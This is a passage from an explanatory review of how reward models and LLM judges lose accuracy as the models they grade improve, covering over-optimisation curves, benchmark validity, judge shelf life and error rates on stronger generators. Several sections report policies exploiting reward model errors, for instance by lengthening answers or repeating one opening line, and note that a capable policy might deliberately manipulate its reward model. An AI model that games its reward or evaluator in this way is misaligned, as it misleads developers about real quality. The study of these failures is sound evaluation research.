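Most of the benefit comes from the first 16 answers. Beyond 147 answers, each increase makes the chosen answer slightly worse on average, but the small reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their peaks came later and were higher. More training data also helped, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit formula for its effect. In their experiments, a KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance, so it worked only as a way of stopping early.

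Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000. Their reinforcement-learning formula also seems to apply more widely than they had tested. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods that train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. These methods also led to over-optimisation, so developers can't avoid it just by leaving out the reward model.

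A developer cannot use these results to find a safe stopping point in advance, because α and β have to be estimated from data on true quality. The gold model also leaves out errors in human labels. Bai and colleagues noticed, for example, that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. If a policy learned to invent links, comparing it with those same raters' preferences would not reveal the problem.

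### Better answers and exploited mistakes

A reward model may grade a new policy's answers less accurately for two different reasons, both of which look like drift. The policy may write better or less familiar answers, which would be harder to grade however the policy was trained. Or training may have pushed the policy towards answers that this reward model overrates.

Testing an evaluator on answers from a held-out generator can detect errors that arise because a new system is better than or different from earlier ones, but only if the held-out generator is better or different in the relevant way. The test can't detect errors that arise because a policy was trained against the evaluator's score. A held-out generator produces answers that the evaluator overrates only by accident, whereas a policy that has trained against the score for weeks may produce little else.

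Selection creates a gap between reward and quality even if the reward model remains exactly as accurate as it was in testing. Suppose the reward is the true quality of an answer plus an independent random error, both with bell-shaped distributions centred on zero. Gao and colleagues show that an answer with reward s then has an expected true quality of

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

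If quality and random error contribute equally to the variation in reward, an answer chosen for its reward of 2 has an expected quality of only 1, because on average half of its reward is luck. Expected quality still rises with reward, so this kind of error can explain disappointing gains but not a decline. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse among the unusual answers that training favors. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better, which may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

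Gao and colleagues also have some direct evidence that a stronger policy and an over-optimised one are different problems. They optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small reward model. The larger policy wrote better answers from the start and gained less from optimisation. But its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point, and the gap between the reward and the gold score was nearly the same, so the stronger policy did not exploit the reward model more. This evidence is weak because it covers only two sizes, and they warn that much more capable policies might manipulate a reward model deliberately, which their curves would not capture.

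A developer could tell the two causes apart by collecting human labels on answers from two policies of similar quality, only one of which was trained against the reward model. If the reward model is equally inaccurate on both, it needs training examples of better or more varied answers. If it is inaccurate only on the policy trained against it, that policy has learned to exploit its errors, and examples from another strong model may not help.

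Sometimes neither problem appears. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that outputs the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers adjusted these probabilities using answers from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, then froze the judge and used it to train a different model, Qwen3-1.7B. Because the questions had answer keys, they checked the judge on all 25,600 answers that the policy wrote in training. The judge's probabilities differed from the true share of correct answers by an average of 7.4 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy.

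This was in effect a held-out-generator test followed by training against the evaluator, and the evaluator stayed valid throughout. The test was an easy one, though, because the policy was small, the answers were either right or wrong, and the run was much shorter than the 150,000 samples at which the scores of Bai and colleagues' reward models diverged.

### Do benchmark scores predict a good policy?

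Developers choosing a ready-made reward model want to know whether a policy trained on it will perform well. They usually look at a benchmark, which instead measures the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers from many models.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained policies with several reward models and had Chatbot Arena users vote on the policies' answers. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, the first widely used reward model benchmark, tended to produce worse policies.

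Frick and colleagues designed their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, to resemble training conditions more closely. It includes 16,038 votes between answers from 20 leading models, and 2,555 prompts that each have 32 answers from the same model, checked automatically for correctness. A reward model must therefore find the right answer among many similar ones, as it would in training. On one set of programming problems, many reward models chose worse answers as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. Accuracy on pairs of right and wrong programs ranged from 44% to 74% among the dedicated reward models, so some did no better than guessing.

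Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well scores on their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, predict a reward model's ability to pick good answers. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, mostly with one good answer and three bad ones. They ran 113 reward models on it, then had each one choose among 16 answers from a single policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven standard tests. The benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on those tests.

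The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 over nine tests, with each of 17 reward models. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies, with averages around 60.

How closely the reward model was related to the policy mattered more. Results dropped sharply when developers had built the reward model from a different starting model than the policy's, even if its benchmark score was among the highest. One such pairing used a reward model based on Llama 3.1 Instruct to train the Tulu policy, even though both descend from the same base model. Training the reward model on a different set of prompts also hurt results. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own policy rather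 than download the reward model itself.

The benchmark predicts best-of-16 results better than reinforcement learning results, which makes sense because choosing from 16 answers barely moves the policy, as the worked example shows. The reward model is therefore still grading answers like those in the benchmark. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further.

Later studies mostly agree, including those on generative reward models, which write out their reasoning or verdict as text.

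- *R-Align* (2026) trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with two generative reward models that had similar benchmark scores. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.
- In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), an early version of a judge, with an accuracy of 79.2%, trained a better policy than a later and more accurate version did. Another policy earned high marks from the study's gold model while starting 94% of its answers with the same line.
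- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a reward model with 7 billion parameters improved its policy's results largely by making the answers longer. One with 72 billion kept lengths much steadier. Vulnerability to this kind of exploitation mattered more than the score on RewardBench.
- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models allow for individual users' tastes. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of only 0.26 with their best-of-n results and 0.37 with their PPO results. It still did better than two rival benchmarks, which reached 0.14 at most.

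A poor benchmark score is a good reason to reject a reward model. Above a moderate level, the score is a weak predictor of which reward model will train the best policy, so developers have to train a policy and test it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends judging the policy by independent tests and not only by the reward model that trained it. It also suggests looking for answers with unusually high rewards but little other evidence of quality.

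### Refreshing the reward model

Bai and colleagues tested the obvious remedy by collecting new labels on the current policy's answers and training a new reward model, roughly weekly for about five weeks. To check whether extra data alone explained the improvement, they trained policies with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One held only answers from the basic model, while the other held equal shares from the basic model, the best-of-n process and the recent policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed set.

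Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of how much refreshing could help. If a developer splits the distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each, the predicted score becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true score with a single reward model peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7. It then falls to −2.1, far below the starting policy, when d reaches 10.9. With four reward models used in turn, the score peaks at 5.4 at that same distance, so the peak is four times as high as with a single model and takes four times the distance to reach.

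That is too optimistic, as Gao and colleagues partly acknowledge. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same, so that each new reward model is as useful for its policy as the first was. Bai and colleagues' drop from 74% to 67% suggests that judging answers gets harder as they improve. Refreshing the reward model also doesn't remove the error already included in α, such as random noise in the rewards.

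New human labels are slow to collect, so several groups now update the reward model as the policy trains. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the policy is a judge that writes critiques, and a second model scores them. Each training step first updates the second model on examples with human feedback, then uses it to score the rest. This lets the second model adapt to changes in how the critiques are written while staying grounded in human feedback.

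*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) goes further and uses no new labels. The reward model scores a group of the policy's answers, discards the ambiguous ones, sorts the rest into good and bad, and trains on the result. This may sharpen distinctions it already draws correctly on unfamiliar answers. But if it confidently overrates a certain kind of answer, it will sort those answers as good, and the update will reinforce the mistake.

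## Fine-tuned judges tested on a later generation of models

Meta's reward models went out of date within weeks, but the annotation questions and perhaps the users had changed along with the policy. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of changing the models being judged by keeping the questions fixed. They trained LLM judges on answers from one group of models, then tested them on answers from a much stronger and mostly newer group.

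These judges were fine-tuned, meaning that each was a general language model trained further solely to judge. Developers fine-tune judges because a small model can then match a much larger one at lower cost. However, Huang, Bu and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that fine-tuned judges could beat GPT-4 on test sets resembling their training data but generalised less well. *JudgePanel* (2026) also reports that specialised judges, including two with 70 billion parameters, do not consistently beat general models.

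### How the experiment worked

Singh and colleagues used two collections of questions with known answers. DeepScaleR has 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro has 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from science to law. Nine open models answered each question 20 times. The four weak models, such as Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, solved 17% to 26% of the DeepScaleR problems, while the five strong ones, such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, solved 42% to 50%. On MMLU-Pro, the weak models solved 34% to 43% and the strong ones 56% to 69%.

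The judge had to pick the right answer from a pair containing one right and one wrong answer to the same question. Both answers came from the same generator, so a judge could not succeed by learning which model usually does better. The weak and strong test sets covered the same questions, so harder questions could not explain a lower score on the strong set. The researchers never trained a judge on answers written by its own base model, in case the judge favoured them.

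The researchers built judges from three base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. GPT-4o wrote several judgments of each training pair, each with an explanation and a verdict, and the answer key showed which verdicts were correct. They tried three training recipes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to imitate correct judgments. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows the judge a correct and an incorrect judgment of the same pair and makes the correct one more likely relative to the incorrect one. The third recipe does both at once.

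LLM judges often favour an answer because of its position, so each judge saw every test pair in both orders and got credit only if it was right both times. A judge that always picked the first answer would score zero. One that guessed at random each time would score 25%, so a score of 45% is better than chance even though it is below 50%.

### Four measures of shelf life

Write J_weak for a judge trained on weak generators' answers and J_strong for one trained on strong generators' answers. Acc_strong(J_weak) is then the first judge's accuracy on strong answers, and so on. Singh and colleagues defined four differences:

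FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

BackCompatibility = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

CompatibilityShift = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_strong)

FutureProof is negative if a judge trained on weak answers does worse on strong answers than on weak ones. RefreshAdvantage is the gain on strong answers from replacing that judge with one trained on strong answers. BackCompatibility is the effect of the same replacement on weak answers. CompatibilityShift is negative if the new judge does worse on weak answers than on strong ones.

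With Mistral 24B and the combined recipe, for example, the weak-trained judge scored 71.4% on weak answers and 65.2% on strong ones. The strong-trained judge scored 68.5% on weak answers and 71.1% on strong ones. FutureProof is therefore −6.2 points (65.2 − 71.4) and RefreshAdvantage is 5.9 points (71.1 − 65.2). The table gives all four measures in percentage points, calculated from raw accuracies on questions the judges had not seen in training. There are no MMLU-Pro results for Llama.

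| Questions | Base model | Recipe | FutureProof | Refresh­Advantage | Back­Compatibility | Compatibility­Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Llama 8B | SFT | −4.1 | 0.3 | −1.9 | 1.9 |
| | | DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 | 0.2 | −1.3 |
| | | Combined | −3.2 | 4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| | Ministral 8B | SFT | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| | | DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 | −2.0 |
| | | Combined | −3.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 | −2.0 |
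| | Mistral 24B | SFT | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| | | DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 |
| | | Combined | −6.2 | 5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Ministral 8B | SFT | −0.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| | | DPO | −1.0 | 2.3 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| | | Combined | −1.1 | 3.2 | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| | Mistral 24B | SFT | −1.8 | 2.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| | | DPO | −0.7 | 3.0 | 1.3 | −0.9 |
| | | Combined | −1.0 | 4.4 | 1.4 | −2.0 |

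All fifteen FutureProof values are negative, with an average loss of 3.6 points on DeepScaleR and 0.9 on MMLU-Pro. These losses are much smaller than those of the early image detectors when diffusion models arrived. Every RefreshAdvantage value is positive, averaging 4.1 points on DeepScaleR and 2.7 on MMLU-Pro.

Singh and colleagues gave no confidence intervals. With 2,500 pairs in each test set, the sampling error of a FutureProof value is, by a rough calculation, nearly three points either way. Seven of the nine losses on DeepScaleR are larger than that, but none of the six on MMLU-Pro is. All six are in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real loss, but weaker evidence than six separate experiments would give because the judges graded the same pairs. The loss on mathematics is therefore well established, while the loss on MMLU-Pro could be close to zero.

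There is only weak evidence for Singh and colleagues' suggestion that larger judges benefit more from new data. They attribute the largest gain from retraining, 7.6 points, to Mistral 24B with DPO, but according to their raw accuracies it belongs to Ministral 8B with the combined recipe. With DPO on DeepScaleR, Mistral 24B gained 4.4 points, about the same as Ministral 8B and less than Llama 8B. The larger judge did gain slightly more on MMLU-Pro.

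### Harder answers or outdated training

A judge might lose accuracy on strong answers because they are harder for any judge to grade, or because it was trained on nothing like them. The four measures can help to separate these causes. Adding and subtracting Acc_strong(J_strong) in the definition of FutureProof gives

FutureProof = [Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak)] − RefreshAdvantage

The term in brackets compares two judges, each grading the kind of answer it was trained on. If strong answers were harder even for a judge with up-to-date training, this term should be negative. It averages +0.5 on DeepScaleR, so the average loss of 3.6 points there breaks down as 0.5 − 4.1. On MMLU-Pro it averages +1.7. It is positive in twelve of the fifteen cases, and the only clearly negative values are −3.9 and −2.0, for the two 8B judges trained with SFT on DeepScaleR. By this breakdown, outdated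 training accounts for the whole average loss.

That is probably too optimistic, because the bracket changes the judge as well as the answers. If strong answers are simply better training material, the strong-trained judge will be better at grading in general, and this could hide a real increase in difficulty. A more even-handed split averages over both judges:

effect of difficulty = (FutureProof − CompatibilityShift) / 2

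effect of unfamiliarity = (FutureProof + CompatibilityShift) / 2

The effect of difficulty is the average change in accuracy when the two judges move from weak answers to strong ones. The effect of unfamiliarity is the average change when a judge grades the kind of answer it was not trained on. The two effects add up to FutureProof. On DeepScaleR, the effect of difficulty is −1.0 points and the effect of unfamiliarity is −2.6, so difficulty accounts for a little over a quarter of the loss. On MMLU-Pro, they are about 0 and −1.0. The split itself assumes that unfamiliarity lowers both judges' accuracy by the same amount.

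The base models offer another check, since Singh and colleagues also tested them before any training as judges. They too did worse on strong answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points on DeepScaleR and about 1.3 on MMLU-Pro. Outdated judge training can't be the reason, because they had none. (Some of these scores were so close to the coin-tossing level of 25% that they may reflect position bias more than skill.)

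The average loss on DeepScaleR was 3.5 points for the untrained judges, almost the same as the 3.6 for the weak-trained ones, so training on weak answers apparently didn't make the judges more fragile. Strong answers were harder for them from the start, perhaps because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. Training on weak answers didn't fix this, but training on strong answers did in most cases. *Variation in Verification* (2025) also suggests that strong answers are harder to judge, since GPT-4o's verdicts improved the results of weak and medium generators more than those of strong ones.

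This is good news for anyone who maintains a judge, but it doesn't help much with forecasting, because retraining the judges required tens of thousands of labelled pairs from the strong generators. Nobody can collect those pairs before the generators exist.

### Updating a judge or training a new one

Retraining from scratch for every new generator is expensive, so Singh and colleagues also tried continual training. They took each judge trained with DPO on weak DeepScaleR answers and trained it further on strong answers. The table gives the resulting judges' percentage accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

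| Base model | Answers graded | Trained on weak answers | Then updated on strong answers | Trained only on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Weak | 39.4 | 40.1 | 39.6 |
| | Strong | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral 8B | Weak | 56.4 | 55.3 | 57.2 |
| | Strong | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral 24B | Weak | 68.6 | 66.8 | 66.3 |
| | Strong | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

On strong answers, the judges trained from scratch beat the updated ones by 3.7, 4.3 and 3.7 points, so the table does not support Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the benefit of training from scratch over continual training "largely disappears". The near-zero values they report for Ministral and Mistral match the updated judge's lead over the original weak-trained one, which means that updating brought almost no benefit for those two models.

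Updating improved FutureProof for all three judges, as they also report, but Ministral's value rose from −1.6 to −0.4 only because the judge got worse at grading weak answers. A judge that was equally bad at everything would get a perfect FutureProof value of zero, so FutureProof should always be read alongside raw accuracy.

Continual training may be worth testing for longer, since the update made only one pass through the strong answers, while training from scratch used three. Continual training also raised Ministral's and Mistral's accuracy by about three points on new strong answers to questions from the training set, which suggests that the judges had learned something about those questions. Singh and colleagues did not try training from scratch on weak and strong answers together, although a mixture of old and new answers had produced a better reward model than old answers alone for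 Anthropic's early assistant.

Replacing an old judge is a problem if the new one is worse at grading older systems, which developers still need for comparison. On weak answers, the strong-trained judges did on average only 1.1 points worse than the weak-trained ones on DeepScaleR, and 0.7 points better on MMLU-Pro. Mistral 24B got worse on DeepScaleR, by 2.3 points with DPO and 2.9 with the combined recipe, although Singh and colleagues say that judges trained with DPO consistently improve on older answers. A developer who switches judges should therefore score the older systems again instead of comparing their old scores with a new system's.

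### The cost of unfamiliar questions

New models tend to be tested on new questions, because developers replace tests that have become too easy. To measure the effect of new questions separately, Singh and colleagues kept the generators the same and compared the judges' accuracy on new answers to training questions with their accuracy on answers to unfamiliar questions.

The weak-trained judges lost more points on average when the questions were unfamiliar than when the generators were stronger. On DeepScaleR, they lost 4.6 points on unfamiliar questions and 3.6 with stronger generators. On MMLU-Pro, the losses were 2.5 and 0.9 points. The untrained base models scored less than a point lower on the unfamiliar questions on average, so those questions were not much harder in themselves. The trained judges had probably learned the right answers to some training questions, which would let them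 pick the right solution without following its reasoning.

Mistral 24B trained on strong answers with the combined recipe was the most accurate judge on familiar questions, at 81.3%, but it also had the biggest loss on unfamiliar ones, dropping 10.2 points to 71.1%. SFT usually led to smaller losses, but it also produced less accurate judges in most cases.

Losses from stronger generators and unfamiliar questions can add up. Mistral 24B trained on weak answers with the combined recipe scored 76.9% when both the questions and the generators were familiar, 71.9% with strong generators and familiar questions, and 65.2% with strong generators and unfamiliar questions. A held-out-generator test that reuses the training questions would therefore have overstated this judge's score by nearly seven points. Researchers can avoid this error with existing generators by holding out questions and generators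 together.

Evaluators built in other ways may transfer better to new questions. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares two critics, models that predict how well another model's attempt at a problem will turn out. Both were trained on DeepScaleR, but one generates text and the other outputs only a number. The text-generating critic had only modestly smaller errors on familiar problems, but its mean squared error was less than half as large on AIME24, a harder competition. Generating text does not fully solve the problem, though, because Singh and colleagues' judges had also learned from written explanations.

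Singh and colleagues also did not test reinforcement learning, now a common way to train judges. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), judges trained to give yes-or-no verdicts on single images had to choose the better of two images. The judge trained with SFT did poorly, and the one trained with reinforcement learning did much better. However, *JudgePanel* found that judges trained by reinforcement learning alone did worse than judges of similar size whose training included SFT. Neither result shows how well such judges would grade the output of a stronger generator.

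### Limits of two groups

The strong generators solved about twice as many DeepScaleR problems as the weak ones, and the judges lost 3.6 points. Two groups of generators are too few to show whether another doubling would lower the judges' scores by the same amount, much more, or not at all.

The generators' age, size and strength also changed together. The weak generators came out between June and October 2024 and the strong ones between September 2024 and March 2025, so the "future" models were at most nine months newer. Most of the strong generators used to train and test each judge were successors of weak ones in the same families, such as Gemma 3 after Gemma 2, and may have shared some of their tendencies. A strong model from an unrelated developer might have been harder to judge. All nine generators were far behind today's best models.

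For anyone who relies on held-out-generator tests, the most important omission is an unfamiliar generator of the same strength as those used in training. Singh and colleagues could have left one weak generator out of training and tested the judges on it. If accuracy had dropped by three points there too, the loss on strong answers would have been mostly due to the generators being unfamiliar, and an ordinary held-out-generator test would have predicted it. If accuracy had held, that test would have given false reassurance. The experiment shows that judges lose accuracy on stronger generators, but not whether the usual test would have warned of the loss.

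The researchers could draw pairs from a question only if a generator got it both right and wrong in its 20 attempts. Llama 3.3 70B met this condition on 47% of DeepScaleR questions and 34% of MMLU-Pro questions, since it solved many of the others every time. The test therefore concentrates on questions of medium difficulty for each generator, and it would have too few pairs for a generator that solved nearly everything.

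The labels came from final answers alone, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as right. This may have made some pairs of weak answers unfairly hard to judge. The results also don't cover essays, advice or other work without an answer key. The judges weren't tested on ranking generators, and a judge that loses a few points of accuracy on single pairs may still rank generators correctly.

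### Later results on unfamiliar generators

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports some of the missing comparisons for a different kind of evaluator, a verifier that decides whether a proposed program repair is correct. The verifier, trained with reinforcement learning, rejected 91% of wrong programs made by familiar procedures and 84% of those made by unfamiliar ones. It rejected 79% of wrong programs from a generator excluded from training, and 74% of the wrong repairs that independent systems had produced naturally. It also accepted 78% of the correct alternatives in that last group, so it was not simply rejecting everything. A test on the excluded generator alone would have revealed most of the decline, but would have overstated the rejection rate for naturally produced wrong repairs by five points.

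The same work gives a more hopeful result. With the trained verifier, a basic generator solved 36.5% of problems, up from 31.9%, and a better, trained generator solved 43.0%, up from 38.5%. The gain was almost the same for both, though the better generator was only modestly stronger.

Changing the generator can also affect judges without special training. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested seven judges on the same items, with material generated first by GPT-4o and then by Claude. All seven scored lower on Claude's version, by 17.8 points on average, even though an automatic check had rated the errors in the two versions equally subtle. The ranking of the judges stayed largely the same. A published accuracy figure may therefore be a poor guide to how often a judge will be right about another generator's output, but more useful for choosing between judges.

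Some evaluators have remained useful to much larger generators. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), a small fine-tuned verifier helps an AI agent choose its next action in a simulated environment. The verifier improved every large model it was paired with, although it had never been trained with these models. One model about 20 times the verifier's size improved its success rate from 30% to 38%. However, a model with a 30% success rate makes many mistakes for a verifier to catch, and the result does not show whether the verifier was less accurate than on smaller models.

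Judges also generalise better when they have less to work out. *xVerify* (2025) describes 14 fine-tuned models that check whether an answer matches a reference answer supplied with the question. On a separate set designed to test generalisation, all of them were more than 95% accurate and scored at most 1.6 points lower than on the ordinary test set. Singh and colleagues' judges had no reference answer and had to find the mistake in the reasoning themselves.

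## General-purpose LLM judges and the errors of stronger models

Many people use a general model such as GPT-4o as a judge, without special training. They give it a question, an answer and instructions, and ask for a verdict. The practice has spread fast. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 14,171 papers and found that more of those from 2025 used LLM judges than human evaluation.

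A held-out-generator test adds little for a general-purpose LLM judge. Its training did not use labelled answers from a particular set of generators, so nearly every generator is already held out. Its users need to know how its error rates change as generators improve.

### Fifteen models grade one another

*Variation in Verification* measured this directly. Fifteen models, ranging from Gemma 2 2B to Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o, answered the same questions and then graded answers from all 15, including their own. The questions came from 12 datasets and covered mathematics (2,347 problems), general knowledge (1,196) and reasoning in ordinary language (901). Each model answered every question 64 times, and the judges graded a sample of the answers one at a time, without the answer key.

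Strong generators fail mostly on hard questions, so a simple comparison would have been unfair. The researchers measured the true negative rate only on questions that every generator got wrong at least once, and the true positive rate only on questions that every generator got right at least once.

The true positive rate was mostly above 0.7 and rose towards 1.0 as the generators got stronger, but the true negative rate fell substantially. On mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. The pattern held in all three subjects and for nearly all the judges, including two that reason at length before giving a verdict.

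Qwen2.5 72B has a true negative rate of 0.17 on answers from Qwen3 32B, so even if it accepted every correct answer, its J (the true positive rate plus the true negative rate, minus 1) would be only 0.17. Measured differences in accuracy would then be about a sixth of the real differences.

The researchers' explanation is that weak models make errors that are easy to spot. They used GPT-4.1-mini to look for three kinds in 98,782 wrong answers: self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or fact, and solutions that stop without a final answer. These errors became rarer as the generators got stronger. A strong model might instead miss one case early on and then reason consistently from there to a wrong result.

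This is plausible, but the evidence comes from another LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini. It may have overlooked contradictions more often in the strong models' answers, which is the weakness under study.

Wrong answer keys may also explain part of the drop. If the key to a question is wrong, almost every generator will appear to fail it, so the question will usually pass the researchers' filter. A strong generator will often have given the right answer, and a judge that accepts it will be marked wrong. The size of this effect is unknown, but it would have to be very large to explain the whole drop from 68% to 17%.

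### Higher agreement from a weaker judge

A judge can get worse at finding errors while its headline figures improve. Suppose it grades two generators in turn and accepts 95% of the correct answers from each. The first is right 40% of the time, and the judge rejects 80% of its wrong answers. The second is right 90% of the time, and the judge rejects only half of its wrong answers. Most of the figures below come from the formula for raw scores given earlier.

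| | Earlier generator | Later generator |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really correct | 40% | 90% |
| Answers the judge marks correct | 50% | 90.5% |
| Error in the score | 10 points | 0.5 points |
| Verdicts that are right | 86% | 90.5% |
| Rejected answers that are really wrong | 96% | 53% |
| How a true 5-point gap between two models appears | 3.75 points | 2.25 points |

The judge's verdicts are correct more often on the later generator, and its score is almost exactly right. Both improvements come from the generator, which now gives the judge mostly correct answers to accept. But the judge has become much less useful for comparing models, since a true gap of 5 points between two models appears as only 2.25 points in its scores.

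A longer test can make up for this. Suppose two models are right 90% and 95% of the time and answer separate sets of questions. With perfect grading, each would need to answer about 210 questions for a gap of that size to be just statistically significant. With this judge, each would need to answer about 1,160, or five and a half times as many. For models at 40% and 45%, the judge raises the number from about 750 to 1,360, which is less than double.

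More questions won't fix a comparison between two models if the judge catches one model's mistakes more often than the other's. Suppose two generators are both right 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers from each. It rejects 80% of the first generator's wrong answers, because they are clumsy, but only 50% of the second's, because they are coherent. The first scores 72.5% and the second 81.5%. Even if the second were right only 65% of the time, it would still score higher, at about 79%. A developer who chose between them by these scores would be rewarding convincing mistakes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes estimates that account for both of the judge's error rates and let them vary across kinds of output. But estimating these rates requires human labels, and such corrections save few labels when the judge is no more accurate than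 the model it grades.

The fall from 96% to 53% in the table matters to anyone who acts on a judge's warnings. In a medical example from *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), 63% of the warnings from the study's strongest judge would be real if 5% of a clinical AI agent's actions were faulty, but only 25% would be real if 1% were faulty. The judge is the same in both cases. As the agent improves, its supervisors would see more false alarms for each real one, and they might reasonably start to ignore the warnings.

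### Models of similar ability

Developers mostly use judges to compare closely matched models, such as two versions of one model. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) tested whether popular automatic evaluators can do this. One such evaluator is AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed reference model, an early GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins, and a "length-controlled" version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

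Developers of such evaluators usually report a high correlation with users' votes on Chatbot Arena. Xu and colleagues recalculated Kendall's tau using only pairs of models with close scores on the evaluator. The table shows some of their results.

| Evaluator | All pairs | Under 10 points apart | Under 5 points apart | Under 2 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.869 | 0.730 | 0.517 | 0.196 |
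| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.763 | 0.616 | 0.319 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.207 |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 0.633 | 0.333 | 0.384 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.555 | 0.076 |

A tau of 0.196 means that length-controlled AlpacaEval and the voters ranked about 60% of the pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing. Recent papers typically report improvements of about two points on these evaluators, so many of those improvements are weak evidence that people would prefer the new model. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10, a typical improvement is about half a point, and tau for models less than half a point apart was only 0.349.

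These figures don't show that judges do worse on strong models. Xu and colleagues selected pairs that the evaluator itself scored as nearly equal, which partly explains the low correlation, and voters' rankings of such close pairs are noisy too. The problem still matters in practice, because a developer with a two-point gain is also comparing nearly equal scores.

Xu and colleagues also show how an evaluator can become less valid as models improve, even if its judge never makes a mistake. An evaluator with a fixed reference model can separate two models only if the reference sometimes beats them and sometimes loses. If the reference beats both every time, both score zero, and if later models beat it every time, they all score 100%. The researchers demonstrated the effect using only human votes, by ranking models on how often each beat one fixed opponent in Chatbot Arena and comparing the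 result with the official ranking, which uses all the votes. Tau between the two rankings ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 across the ten opponents they tried. It was lowest for AlpacaEval's own reference model, although that model was the best of the ten at ranking the top quarter of models.

Several reference models might be better than one. WildBench, another evaluator of this kind, averages over three. Its tau for pairs of models less than two points apart was 0.455, compared with zero or less for each reference alone. However, only 11 pairs among the 21 models were that close, so a tau of 0.455 means that 8 pairs were in the right order and 3 were in the wrong one. When Xu and colleagues spread the same number of AlpacaEval comparisons over several references, its rankings didn't consistently improve.

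Some evidence suggests that judges score good answers less consistently. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored 32 models on 100 writing tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of about 0.99, but agreed less about single answers, and least about the better models' answers. The average correlation between two judges' scores for single answers was 0.81 for raw models with no further training and 0.76 for those trained to reason. The difference is small, and restricted range could explain it, as with translation metrics, if the better models' answers varied less in quality.

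In one of Song and colleagues' examples, a model wrote a pitch to investors for a company selling after-school tutoring in China, a business the government had banned in 2021. Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 9.3. The researchers then had the judges write down relevant background knowledge before scoring. Claude's score dropped to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. So Claude already had the knowledge to find the flaw, but had not applied it to a well-presented answer. The judges' high agreement had hidden this because they had made the same mistake.

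### Raw agreement and kappa

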